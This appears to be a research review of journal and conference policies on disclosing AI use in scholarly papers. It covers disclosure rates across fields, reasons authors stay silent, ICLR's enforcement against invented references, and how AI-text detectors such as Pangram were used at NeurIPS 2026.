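| Elsevier, June 2026 | Substantive changes to text, and anything beyond that | Tool, purpose, extent of oversight | Separate declaration; methods for research uses; image captions | AI as author; AI-made or AI-altered primary research images |
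| Springer Nature, August 2026 | Generative AI, including for copy editing | How they used it, acceptance of accountability | Declaration at the end; methods for research uses | Fabrication; AI reasoning presented as human; most AI-generated images |

Oxford University Press revised its guidance in September 2026, after its own survey found that most researchers were unsure what to disclose. In *Supporting researchers to disclose AI use with confidence*, Heaton (2026) reports that book and article authors should be open about any "significant use" and verify whatever the AI generated. The word "significant" leaves authors with much the same problem as "substantial" did.

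Publishers mostly agree that authors don't need to declare a spelling check, but they disagree about heavier editing. Elsevier requires authors to declare AI translation, as well as AI editing that substantively changes sentence structure. It exempts AI features in assistive technology for people with disabilities, if authors use them solely for accessibility. Springer Nature wants authors to declare AI-assisted copy editing. PLOS exempts language improvements such as spelling and grammar, according to the journal guide Manusights, but a summary of the policy that the illustration company BioRender checked in April 2026 lists no exemptions. An author who moves a rejected paper to another publisher may therefore have to rewrite the declaration, even if the paper hasn't changed.

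*Springer Nature journal policies* (2026) sorts uses of AI by risk rather than by tool. It classes as green the uses that don't influence scholarly judgement, such as polishing language, cleaning data and comparing methodological options. Amber uses, such as recommending statistical tests, spotting patterns in exploratory data and extensive copy editing, may influence that judgement, so they need human oversight and disclosure. Red uses, which Springer Nature does not permit, include fabricating results and letting an LLM generate hypotheses or conclusions that authors present as their own.

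The colours are easy to remember but harder to apply. An LLM asked to compare methodological options will usually recommend one, which turns a green use into an amber one mid-conversation. The red category depends partly on honesty, since it covers presenting an AI-generated hypothesis as human-derived. Whether a use is allowed can therefore depend on whether authors disclose it, which gives them more reason to do so than if disclosure were only paperwork.

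*JAMA*'s bans depend more on the type of document. Authors may no longer use AI to draft opinion pieces, letters or online comments. According to RheumNow, editors had noticed a surge of opinion pieces and letters, often from people with no expertise in the topic, and a rising number of invented references. RheumNow also reports a ban on using AI to generate or format references. But *Generative AI in Publishing* (Yan, Glickman and colleagues, 2026) reports that Yulin Hswen, an associate editor at *JAMA*, described AI use for references as discouraged.

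JAMA's ban on AI-assisted replies to reviewers is unusual, and there is a good reason for it, whether or not JAMA had this reason in mind. These replies are the closest most journals come to questioning an author about the work. A reviewer who asks the kidney researcher why the analysis excluded patients on dialysis wants to know whether the researcher has thought about it. An LLM could write a fluent answer for a researcher who hadn't, and the editor might not notice.

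Rules for images have also become more detailed. Zhang (2026), in *Updated generative AI policies for journals*, counts them among the most important parts of Elsevier's update. Authors may use AI to help draw a flow chart but must say so in the caption. They may use it for a graph only if the graph comes directly from the data by a reproducible method. They must not use it to create or alter a microscope image, a scan or a photograph of a patient, because readers treat these as evidence. Elsevier also bars authors from making graphical abstracts with general-purpose image generators, even though these abstracts contain no evidence, and points them to illustration tools with clear licensing terms.

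### How uniform the rules are

*Artificial intelligence policies in neurology journals* (2026), an audit in *Frontiers in Neurology*, measured how far journals in one field agree. Two investigators independently read the author instructions of 100 leading neurology journals and updated their findings to 31 July 2025. Of the 100 journals, 97 barred AI from authorship and 96 required authors to disclose AI use. The three that did not bar AI authorship had no AI policy, and none of them replied to the investigators' emails.

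The journals agreed less about what authors could do with AI. Of the 100, 93 allowed AI-assisted writing, and 77 allowed AI-generated content while 16 prohibited it. Thirty-seven allowed AI-generated images, 39 prohibited them and 24 gave no rule. Only 14 cited ICMJE in their guidelines, although nearly all had adopted its main principles.

The policies are nearly unanimous partly because many of the journals share a publisher. Springer Nature, Wiley and Elsevier published 47 of the 100, and a publisher often writes one policy for all its titles, so far fewer than 97 organisations made these decisions. Almost all the journals in the sample were highly ranked, so the results provide little evidence about smaller ones. The audit recorded whether a journal required disclosure, but not how much detail it required or what its editors did with the disclosures. The policies it examined also predate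 all the updates in the table.

### When a declaration is missing or false

Few publishers set a fixed penalty for failing to declare AI use. ICMJE warns that this failure may require corrective action and that journals may treat it as misconduct in some circumstances. PLOS notes that undisclosed use can raise concerns among editors, reviewers and readers. It follows up such concerns even after publication, and may correct or retract a paper or attach an editorial notice. According to BioRender's summary, PLOS may also notify the author's institution. At Springer Nature, editors should intervene if accountability or transparency is unclear, and refer breaches to their contact at the publisher.

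These powers are broad enough for the response to match the harm. If the kidney researcher forgot to mention the LLM's code and the code turns out to be sound, a correction would be enough. If the LLM also filled in missing blood test results with plausible numbers, the paper would deserve retraction even if the LLM's use had been fully declared.

Elsevier advises authors to keep a record of the AI tools they used, including prompts, outputs and evidence of how they edited the text, and expects them to provide documentation if an editor asks. These records help an editor check a declaration once there is reason to suspect a problem. They are much less useful for detecting AI use that nobody suspects, since an author who hides it can also claim to have no records.

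### ICLR's enforcement in 2026

ICLR tried to enforce on a large scale its 2026 rule that authors disclose any use of LLMs. Authors had to do so both in the paper and on the submission form. ICLR allowed heavy use, even research produced entirely by an LLM, but required a human author to be accountable for it.

By November 2025, many people had complained about papers and reviews that appeared to be AI-generated. Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025) reported on a scan that found that 9% of submissions were more than 50% AI-generated. On 19 November, ICLR announced that it would desk reject papers whose authors had used LLMs extensively without disclosing it. It would use AI-text detectors to flag papers for area chairs, the volunteers who oversee reviews for a group of papers. Because detectors make mistakes, ICLR would act only if an area chair or senior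 area chair found concrete evidence, such as false claims or invented references.

In March 2026, ICLR (2026) reported in *A Retrospective on the ICLR 2026 Review Process* that invented references were common and fairly easy to find. Software extracted the references from each paper and looked them up in bibliographic databases and through a web search. It raised many false alarms, for example when authors had translated the title of a foreign paper into English, so area chairs checked the flagged references and program chairs checked all of them again. At least three people looked at each flagged paper. ICLR desk rejected every paper with a confirmed invented reference and let authors appeal.

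ICLR desk rejected 779 of 19,525 submissions, or 4%, for violations of all kinds. It said that invented references partly explained why the rate was higher than in earlier years, but it didn't publish separate figures for them or for papers rejected only because their authors hadn't declared AI use. The number rejected only for a missing declaration must be small compared with the number of missing declarations. Mohapatra and Pruthi's audit found no declaration in almost 7,000 submissions, nine times the total number of desk rejections, although some of those authors presumably used no LLM.

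In practice, ICLR enforced its responsibility rule much more than its disclosure rule. A paper with one invented reference was rejected even if its author had declared all AI use, while an author who checked every reference was unlikely to be penalised for declaring nothing. This was probably the fairest option available. Anyone can look up a reference, and an author can contest the finding, but a detector's score is very hard to contest. An invented reference is also evidence of carelessness, which matters more to readers than AI use alone. But the method catches only careless authors, and it will catch fewer of them as LLMs get better at looking up their sources.

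### Reporting use and reporting verification

A complete and truthful declaration can still omit what a reviewer most needs to know, which is whether anyone checked the AI's output. The kidney researcher might write that an LLM produced the code for the statistical analysis. The reviewer would then know where an error could have arisen, but not whether anyone looked for one. Mirończuk's central criticism of disclosure rules is that a record of use doesn't show how the author evaluated the output.

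Mirończuk distinguishes routine delegation from "cognitive delegation", in which an author relies on a model's output to decide what to claim or how to support it. Asking an LLM for studies on the two drugs can be either. It is routine if the researcher treats the list as a starting point, reads each study and also searches a database. It is cognitive delegation if the researcher takes the list as complete and concludes from it that nobody has noticed the link before. The declaration "We used an LLM to search the literature" would be true in both cases.

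Mirończuk holds that cognitive delegation can be legitimate, but that the author must evaluate the output in a way that suits the task. This may mean checking sources, running tests, comparing alternatives or explicitly justifying a choice.

PLOS requires authors to explain how they validated the AI's output. *BMJ* asks them to consider adding a summary of the input, the output and how they reviewed it, according to *Reporting the use of AI in horizon scanning*. Frontiers asks for the prompts, which document use more fully but don't show that anyone checked the result. Leung (2026), in *Why AI Disclosure by Authors Still Matters for Capacity, Speed, and Quality*, recommends reporting AI tools in the methods as rigorously as any other research instrument. Kraft (2026), in *AI, libraries, and literacy*, considers verification earlier, in a framework of compliance, verifiability and disclosure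 meant to help authors submitting to the *Journal of the Medical Library Association* decide whether to use AI at all.

Elsevier's suggested wording is weaker. Authors fill in the tool's name and their reason for using it, but the rest of the wording is fixed, including a statement that they reviewed and edited the content "as needed". An author who spent a week testing the code and one who only glanced at it could both truthfully sign that statement.

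The kidney researcher could more usefully write that a colleague had independently rewritten the main analysis and got the same result, and that they had compared 50 patients' records with the data set by hand. A reviewer could ask to see the second analysis, or point out that 50 records are too few to catch a rare error. Mirończuk's objection still applies, since describing a check doesn't prove that the authors understood the analysis. But falsely claiming specific checks is riskier than giving a vague assurance, because an editor can ask for the files.

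### What authors can reconstruct

More detailed declarations also require authors to remember or record more about how they used AI. This problem came up on 2 August 2026, when five current and former journal editors discussed AI policies at the Joint Statistical Meetings. Yan and colleagues published an account of the panel in October. An audience member described consulting many AI models, over about a hundred interactions, while formulating a statistical model. The systems had helped, but the audience member could no longer reconstruct which ones had been involved or the contents of every prompt.

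Paul Albert, co-editor-in-chief of *Statistics in Medicine*, recommended reporting this broad pattern and not attempting the impossible. Minge Xie, who co-edits a statistics journal, agreed that editors needed an account of the process and the AI's role in the methods, not a detailed record of prompts. Hswen disagreed, calling details such as the tool, version, prompts and dates essential for evaluating and reproducing the work.

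Both positions are reasonable, but they seem to concern different uses of AI. If an LLM classified 10,000 patient records, the exact prompt and version are part of the method, and nobody can repeat the study without them. If a hundred conversations helped a statistician arrive at an equation, readers can examine the equation itself, and rerunning the conversations would probably produce a different result. Requiring every prompt in the second case would mostly encourage authors to invent a tidy history or not mention the AI. Keeping records during the work, as Elsevier advises, would help with future papers, though someone would still have to summarize a hundred conversations in a paragraph that a reviewer can use.

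Mark Glickman, who moderated the panel, raised a statistical reason for reporting at least the extent of the exploration. Authors who try many models and then select one may invalidate their usual measures of uncertainty, a problem known as post-selection inference. For example, suppose a researcher runs 20 independent tests of effects that don't exist, each with a 5% chance of a false positive. The chance of at least one false positive is

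*1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%*

A paper that reports only the successful test would make the result look far stronger than it is. AI makes it easy to try another analysis, so a statement such as "we compared about 20 specifications and chose this one because it fitted best" may be more informative than the name and version of the LLM.

Glickman also observed that after enough back-and-forth even an honest author may not know where their own reasoning ended and the AI's began. Albert nevertheless wanted authors to distinguish human from AI contributions when the help was intellectual, as with ideas, simulation designs or proofs. Xie thought that journals couldn't reliably police AI use and should judge the scholarship on its merits, as long as authors were open about it and the intellectual work was theirs. Xie rejected one manuscript after discovering a fabricated reference. Another came with a declaration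 that AI had generated its design and simulation. It looked complete but lacked depth, and the declaration did not make up for that.

Judging papers on their merits works well for weak papers but helps less with a good one whose ideas came mostly from an AI. An audience member asked who should get credit for correct and creative research by a system that cannot be an author. Xie and Lan Wang, a former co-editor of the *Annals of Statistics*, acknowledged that AI may eventually supply a major share of such work. Current authorship rules do not provide for that contribution, and the panel did not settle the question.

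## How often authors disclose, and why many do not

Most leading journals require authors to disclose AI use, yet few published papers contain a disclosure. Measured rates range from about one paper in a thousand to well over half, depending on the field, the year and what the researchers counted. A missing disclosure does not always break a rule, because some authors used no AI or used it only in ways the rules exempt.

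### 76 disclosures in 75,000 papers

*Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge* (He and Bu, 2025; published in *PNAS* in 2026) is the largest study, covering 5,114 highly ranked journals and more than 5.2 million papers from January 2021 to June 2025. About 70% of the journals had an AI policy in January 2025. Of these, 3,556 required disclosure, 27 prohibited AI and 2 allowed it without disclosure. He and Bu found no policy at the other 1,529 journals.

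He and Bu estimated AI use from the adjectives in the papers' abstracts. LLMs favour certain words, so a mixture of human and AI writing should contain those words at a rate somewhere between the two. Suppose an adjective appears in 2% of human abstracts, 10% of AI-generated ones and 4% of those published in a particular month. That month's abstracts look like a mixture that is one quarter AI-generated, since

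*0.75 × 2% + 0.25 × 10% = 4%*

The actual method uses many adjectives at once. It gives an estimate for a group of papers, but it can't show that any single paper contains AI text. Three other methods, including an online AI-text detector, produced similar trends.

To count disclosures, He and Bu used software to search the 164,579 papers whose full text they could obtain for the names of AI tools and words such as "use" and "assist". An LLM then read the matching passages and excluded those in which AI was part of the research but had not helped with the writing. Of the 75,172 papers published since 2023, only 76 (0.1%) disclosed AI writing help. The rate rose from 0.01% in the first quarter of 2023 to 0.43% in the first quarter of 2025.

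In that last quarter, the estimated share of AI content was about 40 times the disclosure rate, which puts it at roughly 17%. He and Bu describe this as one disclosure for every 40 papers with statistical evidence of AI use, which is a little loose because they never identified the 40 papers. Their method also can't distinguish a polished sentence from a generated one, and some journals don't require authors to declare polishing. But even if half of the estimated use was exempt, about 19 in 20 authors who should have disclosed did not.

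### Do journal policies work?

He and Bu also found that AI content grew about as fast in journals with AI policies as in journals without them. Times Higher Education's *Fear of stigma blamed* (2026) reported that disclosure rates did not differ, but the statistical test compared growth in AI use. Almost all of the policies were disclosure rules, which don't ask authors to use less AI, so AI content could have grown equally fast in both groups even if every author in the journals with policies had declared every use.

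A better test would compare how often authors disclosed in journals with and without policies. About two-thirds of the disclosing papers appeared in journals with policies, close to the share of journals that had one. That similarity doesn't establish whether the policies affected disclosure, because the right comparison is with the share of *papers* that appeared in those journals, and 76 disclosures are too few to reveal a modest effect.

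He and Bu also didn't know when each journal had adopted its policy, so they could not separate papers that came before it from papers that came after. By October 2025 nearly 800 more journals required disclosure. Most of these had previously had no policy, so about half of the comparison group soon had one. Authors may also write a paper before they know which journal will accept it, so one journal's rule can influence papers that another publishes. He and Bu acknowledge that publication takes months and that their data may not show the policies' full effects.

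### Engineering, medicine and economics

Cokyasar (2026), in *What Changed in Engineering Writing After Generative AI Chat Assistants*, collected the records of 1.8 million articles from 256 engineering journals and searched a sample of 12,866 full texts for disclosures. Cokyasar counted only statements that an AI tool had helped with the text, and confirmed them by reading the stored documents that the software had flagged. No sampled article from before 2023 contained such a statement. After weighting the sample to match the journals' full output, Cokyasar found disclosures in 1.1% of articles in 2024 and 3.7% in 2025.

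The wording of the articles changed far more than the disclosure rate would suggest. Cokyasar tracked 31 words, most of which LLMs are known to overuse, such as "pivotal" and "showcase". By 2025 they appeared in abstracts about twice as often as expected from the trend before ChatGPT, while four control words from the same formal register became rarer. The share of abstracts with none of the 31 words fell from 67% before ChatGPT to 46% afterwards. Cokyasar warns that the study's design can't establish a cause, but a change this broad is hard to explain if only one author in 27 was using an LLM to write.

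Elsevier published 79 of the 98 articles with disclosures. Its disclosure rate in 2025 was 7.0%, compared with 2.2% at the open-access publisher MDPI, 1.4% at Wiley and none at the American Chemical Society. Elsevier asks authors for a separate declaration in the manuscript, so Cokyasar concludes that the rates depend largely on whether publishers ask. This probably also explains much of the gap with He and Bu's results, since their full texts came mainly from open-access sources, while Cokyasar's sample included subscription articles.

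For *Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature* (2026), Wolfrath, Patel and colleagues ran a commercial AI-text detector on 7,251 articles published in *JAMA Network Open* from January 2022 to March 2025. It flagged 195 as more than 10% AI-generated, and the monthly share of articles flagged rose from zero to about 11%. The journal required disclosure, but only 15 articles acknowledged an LLM's help with writing. Six of those were among the 195, so about 3% of the flagged articles contained a disclosure.

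Neither number is exact. The detector flagged up to 2.2% of articles a month even before LLMs were popular, and most of those were probably false alarms. Wolfrath and colleagues also searched the acknowledgements for the names of particular models, such as ChatGPT and Claude, so they would have missed an author who thanked "an AI writing assistant". Both problems make disclosure among LLM users look rarer than it was. But the detector also missed nine of the 15 articles that did disclose, perhaps because the LLM had only edited a few sentences, so it may have missed many authors who used an LLM without disclosing it.

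Economists disclose more often. *AI and the research assistant* (Fourie, 2026) examined 24 series of working papers, which economists circulate before a journal publishes them. The share disclosing AI use rose from almost nothing in early 2023 to about one in five between July and October 2026. Fourie also ran a detector trained on economics articles, which flagged about one in seven of the papers that disclosed AI use. Of all the papers it flagged, about one in eight disclosed.

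Judging by these fractions, the two groups were similar in size but contained mostly different papers, probably because they reflect different kinds of help. About four in five disclosures mentioned tasks such as coding, data preparation, literature search or analysis, which leave no trace in the prose of an introduction. A flagged paper may contain heavily edited prose that the author didn't think worth mentioning. Some of the mismatch must also come from detector error. A researcher who estimated AI use in economics from prose alone would miss most of the papers whose authors say they used it.

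### Why ICLR's rate is so much higher

Mohapatra and Pruthi audited ICLR 2026 submissions and found that 64% contained a declaration. That is 640 times the rate He and Bu found, but a difference in honesty between machine learning researchers and others does not explain the whole gap.

Whether authors are asked directly probably makes the biggest difference to how often they disclose. ICLR put the question on its submission form and threatened desk rejection. Most of the journals in He and Bu's study expected authors to add a statement to the methods or acknowledgements, and only a few collected it through the submission system or cover letter. In medicine, *How Often Researchers Disclose Use of AI in Their Papers* (2026) describes two research letters in which 3.3% to 5.7% of authors submitting to JAMA Network and BMJ journals disclosed AI use. Those rates are low, but many times the 0.2%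 that Wolfrath and colleagues found in published acknowledgements at one JAMA Network journal.

Stronger evidence comes from ICLR 2027, whose rules make an AI section compulsory. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues, 2026) examined this section in 160 randomly drawn submissions. No authors said they had used no AI. In 61 papers they reported help with writing and similar tasks, in 37 help with code, in 37 help with the research itself, and in 24 research work that AI had done largely on its own. The remaining paper mentioned AI only as part of its method. It seems unlikely that over a third of authors had used no AI for the 2026 meeting, though use had no doubt grown since then.

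The studies also counted different things. Cokyasar, He and Bu, and Wolfrath and colleagues counted only help with writing, so an author who declared AI-written code would not appear in their figures. Mohapatra and Pruthi counted any help mentioned in a dedicated statement. They also included rejected and withdrawn papers, while the journal studies could include only published ones.

Disclosure rates also vary by field and date. Machine learning researchers adopted LLMs early and know that their colleagues use them. Mathematicians have begun to disclose at high rates even on a preprint server, where authors post papers before peer review. In *On AI statements in mathematics papers*, De Bie (2026) looked at 152 new papers from one week in September 2026 and found that 40% disclosed AI use, mostly for the mathematics itself, 4% stated that the authors had used none, and 56% contained no statement.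 Much of the journal data is older, from 2023 and 2024, when fewer authors used AI and many of the rules were new.

| Papers | What the researchers counted | Share disclosing |
|---|---|---|
| Highly ranked journals, since 2023 (He and Bu) | Help with writing | 0.1% |
| *JAMA Network Open*, 2022 to March 2025 (Wolfrath and colleagues) | Help with writing from a named model | 0.2% |
| Engineering journals, 2025 (Cokyasar) | Help with writing | 3.7% |
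| Economics working papers, July to October 2026 (Fourie) | Any help in producing the paper | About 20% |
| Mathematics preprints, September 2026 (De Bie) | Any help | 40% |
| ICLR 2026 submissions (Mohapatra and Pruthi) | Any help, in a dedicated statement | 64% |

### Unclear rules, habit and weak enforcement

The best evidence on why authors don't disclose AI use is a 2026 Oxford University Press survey of more than 2,600 researchers worldwide. According to Heaton, respondents strongly supported disclosure in general, but 74% were unclear about what they should disclose. One admitted making AI use "undetectable" for this reason. Times Higher Education's *Researchers ‘not fully disclosing’ AI use, OUP survey reveals* (2026) reported that nearly half of journal authors did not fully acknowledge their AI use.

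Many authors are apparently never asked whether they used AI. Of the respondents in Research Agenda's *AI and the research system* (2026), 1,119 had published a journal article in the previous year. Among them, 42% said the journal had asked about AI use, 40% said it hadn't and 18% weren't sure. Among those who had published a book, 52% said nobody had asked, as did 61% of grant applicants. These figures rely on memory, and some authors may have forgotten a box they clicked past. Still, 96 of the 100 neurology journals in the audit described earlier required disclosure in their instructions, so authors are evidently less likely to notice a rule there than a question on the form.

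Habits also affect disclosure. Only 36% of the Oxford respondents kept a record of their AI use during research, and those who don't may struggle to write an accurate declaration months later. The survey's analysts sorted respondents into five types. The "carefree casuals" were less likely to keep records and more common among late-career researchers, while the "frustrated trailblazers" had gained the most from AI and worried most about the paperwork of disclosing it. De Bie's experience suggests that a reminder can be enough for some authors. De Bie sent emails requesting a statement for all 152 mathematics papers and received 33 replies, in which several authors promised to add one when they revised their papers. Authors who meant to hide their AI use would probably not have answered, so the replies are weak evidence of how common deliberate concealment is.

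Fear of stigma is also common. In the Oxford survey, 44% were concerned that disclosing AI use would make others think less of their work. He and Bu suggest that this fear explains the low disclosure rates they found, but they measured texts and had no data on motives, so this is a guess. The survey doesn't show how many researchers kept quiet about using AI because of this fear.

Journals do little to calm this fear. *AI Disclosure Without Protection* reviews 15 policy documents from ten major publishers and AI conferences. All ten specified what authors must disclose, but only Wiley stated that disclosed AI use was not a reason for rejection, and none offered an appeal specifically for authors who thought a reviewer had held their disclosure against them. A few journals outside that sample offer some reassurance, such as the *Journal of Clinical Investigation*, which has a "no penalty"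 statement.

Authors also have little to fear if they don't disclose. ICLR made an unusual effort to enforce its rule in 2026, yet most submissions without a declaration still went to reviewers. Most journals check only if someone complains. There is little direct evidence that weak enforcement causes nondisclosure, since no one has compared otherwise similar journals with strict and lax enforcement. ICLR's high disclosure rate fits this explanation, but ICLR also asked the question more prominently, and its results can't separate the effect of enforcement from that of prominence.

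### Do readers mark down disclosed AI use?

The fear of stigma has some basis. The best-known evidence is a set of 13 experiments that Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann published in 2025, covering supervisors, professors, analysts and creative professionals. People who disclosed using AI for a task were trusted less than people who didn't. *Uneven Use, Similar Trust* (2026) notes that Schilke and Reimann attribute this to a loss of perceived legitimacy. But they also found that people were trusted even less when a third party exposed their AI use, as *Player Perceptions of Generative AI in Games* (2026) points out, so hiding it preserves more trust only if it is unlikely to be discovered.

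Later experiments have found a similar penalty in several other settings, but not all. In *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* (2026), participants gave creative writing lower marks when they believed AI had written it or helped write it, and several interventions meant to remove the effect failed. *Uneven Use, Similar Trust* reports that disclosure in advertising had both positive and negative effects. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) found that detailed disclosures on news stories lowered readers' trust but a one-line disclosure did not, even though readers said they preferred the details. This is a problem for journals, which want detailed declarations because vague ones are of little use to reviewers.

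Research papers differ from short stories and news articles in that a reader of a paper on, say, kidney damage mainly wants to know whether the result is right, while readers of fiction may value having a human author for its own sake. The study closest to this situation, *LLM or Human?* (Akpinar, Avula and colleagues, 2026), found that disclosure helped. It showed abstracts of machine learning papers to 69 people with relevant expertise. Each abstract came in three versions: the original, one that an LLM had edited, and one that an LLM had written from the full paper. Half of the experiment compared readers who knew which version was which with readers who had to guess. Those who knew rated all three versions higher and chose the edited version most often, according to Leysen and colleagues' summary.

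This is encouraging for authors who use an LLM to polish their text, but it doesn't fully show how disclosing compares with staying silent. Readers in the guessing group had to estimate how much an LLM had contributed, which invites suspicion, so the experiment compares disclosure with suspicion. An author who stays silent hopes readers won't think about AI at all, and Akpinar and colleagues had no group of readers like that. Their participants also judged abstracts of peer-reviewed work from before ChatGPT, and didn't have to decide whether to publish it.

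Leysen and colleagues found no study of whether an AI-use statement alone changes a human reviewer's rating of a paper. They instead tested AI reviewers, which some conferences now use to assist human ones. They took 150 ICLR 2027 submissions and changed only the AI-use statement. One version declared no AI use, and others declared help with writing, code or research. Another stated that an AI agent had planned and run the experiments while the authors reviewed each step, and the most extreme credited AI with everything. Six AI models then produced 23,652 reviews.

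None of the six AI reviewers gave significantly different ratings when the statement disclosed AI help with writing, code and research than when it said no AI was used. All six gave lower average ratings when the statement credited an AI agent with all the work, and for three of them the drop was significant. In a simulated conference where one AI reviewer alone chose the papers, these significant penalties led it to reject an extra 8 to 18 of every 100 papers it would otherwise have accepted. Each level of AI use had only one wording, so the models may have reacted partly to the wording. AI reviewers may also be more or less forgiving than people.

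The experiments suggest that readers penalise disclosure mainly when they think AI has replaced the author. Leysen and colleagues cite earlier work with similar results. Readers discounted AI-generated writing more than AI-edited writing, and an "AI-generated" label did the most harm when people took it to mean full automation. An author who had an LLM correct the grammar therefore probably has little to fear from saying so, while one who delegated the experiments to an agent has more reason to worry. Readers also need a declaration most in the second case.

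### When silence pays

A simple calculation shows how even a small penalty can make silence attractive. ICLR accepted 27.4% of submissions in 2026. Suppose that disclosing substantial AI help would lower a typical author's chance from 27% to 24%, and that ICLR rejects the paper if it catches an author hiding such help. The 24% is only an illustration, since nobody has measured the effect with human reviewers. If *c* is the chance that ICLR catches a silent author, that author's chance of acceptance is

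*27% × (1 − c)*

Silence gives the author better odds as long as this is more than 24%, which means

*c < 1 − 24/27 ≈ 11%*

Silence is advantageous only below a threshold equal to the proportion of acceptances that disclosure would lose, here one in nine. If disclosure lowered the chance of acceptance only to 26%, the threshold would be about 4%. If it lowered the chance to 18%, the threshold would be 33%.

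At ICLR in 2026, the extra risk of desk rejection from not declaring LLM use was probably well below 11%. The number of desk rejections for violations of all kinds equalled 11% of the number of submissions without a declaration, but it included papers rejected for invented references, which a declaration would not have saved.

The calculation also treats detection as no worse than an ordinary rejection, after which the author can submit the paper elsewhere. A finding of misconduct could cost the author a job or the trust of colleagues. Suppose the author would consider this additional harm as bad as losing one accepted paper. Silence then pays only if

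*27% × (1 − c) − c > 24%*

which requires *c* to be below about 2.4%. A journal that can't catch many authors can therefore still deter them with harsher penalties, though harsh penalties are hard to justify when the rules are as unclear as most researchers find them.

Honesty matters as well. An author who cares about being truthful as much as about three percentage points of acceptance has reason to disclose even if nobody could ever find out. Fourie includes this motive in a model of how a team decides. Each author suffers a personal cost *b* from withholding the truth, and a loss of reputation *s* if readers are certain that this author used the AI. Readers also suspect silent papers, and *r* is the probability that they think a silent paper used AI. For a paper with *n* authors that doesn't say who used it, each author's net gain from disclosing is

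*b − (s/n)(1 − r)*

If *s* is 10 and there is one author, an author who discloses AI use loses 8 units of reputation when readers suspect 20% of papers without a disclosure, and 2 units when they suspect 80%. As more readers assume that everyone uses AI, staying silent protects authors less, so a weaker attachment to honesty is enough to make them disclose.

In Fourie's data, papers by single authors disclosed AI use more often than papers by teams, and among papers by the same economist the number of authors made no detectable difference. These results don't support the model's further implication that larger teams should disclose more readily because the stigma is spread over more people. Teams may contain more people who object to a disclosure, or the stigma may be weaker in economics than the model assumes.

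These calculations all assume that one author's choice changes while everyone else's behaviour stays the same. Conferences such as ICLR accept a limited share of papers, so much of the disadvantage comes from being among the few who disclose. If every author who used an agent disclosed it and reviewers marked them all down equally, their ranking relative to one another would not change. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) argues on similar grounds that voluntary disclosure can't produce a workable standard. It draws on the economics of adverse selection, in which buyers who can't tell good products from bad ones pay less for all of them, and sellers of good products leave the market. By this reasoning, authors who would have disclosed learn to keep quiet when they see that competitors who don't disclose do better.

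A compulsory section makes it much harder for authors to say nothing about their AI use, but they can still understate it. Leysen and colleagues found that most real ICLR 2027 statements described AI as helping the authors, in phrases that could fit almost any share of the work. Authors who handed the experiments to an agent can still write that AI "assisted" with them, and few reviewers could tell how much the statement left out.

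## Checking declarations with AI-text detectors and writing records

An editor who suspects that authors have understated their use of AI can run the paper through an AI-text detector, software that estimates from the wording alone whether AI generated a text. The editor can also ask for a writing record, meaning drafts, version history or logs of AI conversations that show how the text was written. In 2026 one track of the NeurIPS conference used both methods and rejected 178 papers largely because of a detector's scores.

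### What a detector measures

Most detectors are AI models trained on large numbers of human and AI-generated texts to recognise differences in vocabulary and phrasing. Pangram and Originality.ai, two commercial products, work this way. A third, GPTZero, relies on how predictable the wording is and whether some passages are much more predictable than others, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that compared all three.

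A detector gives each text a score, and somebody has to decide how high the score must be to count as a flag. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, define the two errors that can result:

*false positive rate = probability that a human-written text scores at or above the threshold*

*false negative rate = probability that an AI-generated text scores below the threshold*

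Raising a detector's threshold reduces false positives but usually increases false negatives. Jabarian and Imas suggest that an institution first decide how many false accusations it can tolerate, for example one in 200 human-written texts. It would then set each detector's threshold to stay within that limit and compare how much AI text the detectors still catch.

Even a perfect detector could not show who proposed a hypothesis, chose a statistical test or wrote the code. If an LLM suggested a lemma and wrote the code for the experiments, but the researcher wrote the paper, a detector would correctly classify the paper as human-written, although most disclosure rules cover both kinds of help. Such cases are common, and most of the economics disclosures in Fourie's study mentioned help that leaves no trace in the prose.

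A detector's score is easy to mistake for a measurement of how much of a text is AI-written. *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026) warns against reading Pangram's percentages this way. It adds that, according to Pangram's documentation for version 4.1, the detector can't judge AI translations or reference lists, and errors can occur when software extracts text from a PDF. A conference that requires authors to disclose AI translation, as ICLR does for 2027, therefore can't rely on this detector to check whether they did.

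### How many flagged papers are AI-written?

The false positive rate is the chance that a human-written paper gets flagged. An editor looking at a flagged paper needs to know something else, the chance that AI wrote it. That also depends on how common AI-written papers are:

*share of flagged papers that are AI-written = p × t / (p × t + (1 − p) × f)*

Here *p* is the proportion of papers that are AI-written, *t* is the proportion of AI-written papers that the detector catches, and *f* is the false positive rate.

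The NeurIPS track had 969 submissions. If AI wrote 30% of them and the detector catches 90% of those, it correctly flags about 262 papers. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, it also wrongly flags about one of the 678 human-written papers, and 99.7% of its flags are correct. At a rate of 5%, it wrongly flags about 34, and 89% of its flags are correct.

A high false positive rate makes a detector's flags less reliable when AI-written papers are rare. If AI wrote only 1% of the 969 papers, the detector would catch about nine of them. With a false positive rate of 5%, it would also flag 48 human-written papers, so only 15% of its flags would be correct. With a rate of 0.1%, it would flag just one human-written paper, and about 90% of its flags would be correct.

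The inputs to this formula are uncertain. Nobody knows *p* in advance, and estimates of it often come from a detector. The false positive rate is an average over many authors, and the risk may be much higher for someone who naturally writes like an LLM. The rate also depends on the rule being enforced. Flagging a human-written paper that an LLM polished is a false positive if the rule allows polishing, but not if it forbids all AI use.

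### The NeurIPS 2026 position paper track

Position papers argue for a view about what should be done, whereas most conference papers report completed research. In its call for position papers, NeurIPS set an AI policy separate from the one for the main conference. Authors could use AI in the underlying research, but the final paper had to be "substantially written by human authors", with AI used only for copy-editing or similar peripheral changes. At submission, they had to state how they had used AI, if at all, and attest that they had followed the rule. Breaking the policy could lead to desk rejection.

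According to a NeurIPS (2026) blog post, the track's chairs checked the submissions with Pangram after the May deadline, under an agreement that the company would retain none of the data. Pangram version 3.3.2 divides a paper into windows of about 250 to 350 words and estimates the probability that each window contains AI-generated text. It flags a window if that probability exceeds 0.75. The paper's score is the percentage of its windows that are flagged, so a paper with 24 flagged windows out of 30 scores 80%. A flagged window can also contain human writing, so a paper can score 100% even if AI didn't write every sentence.

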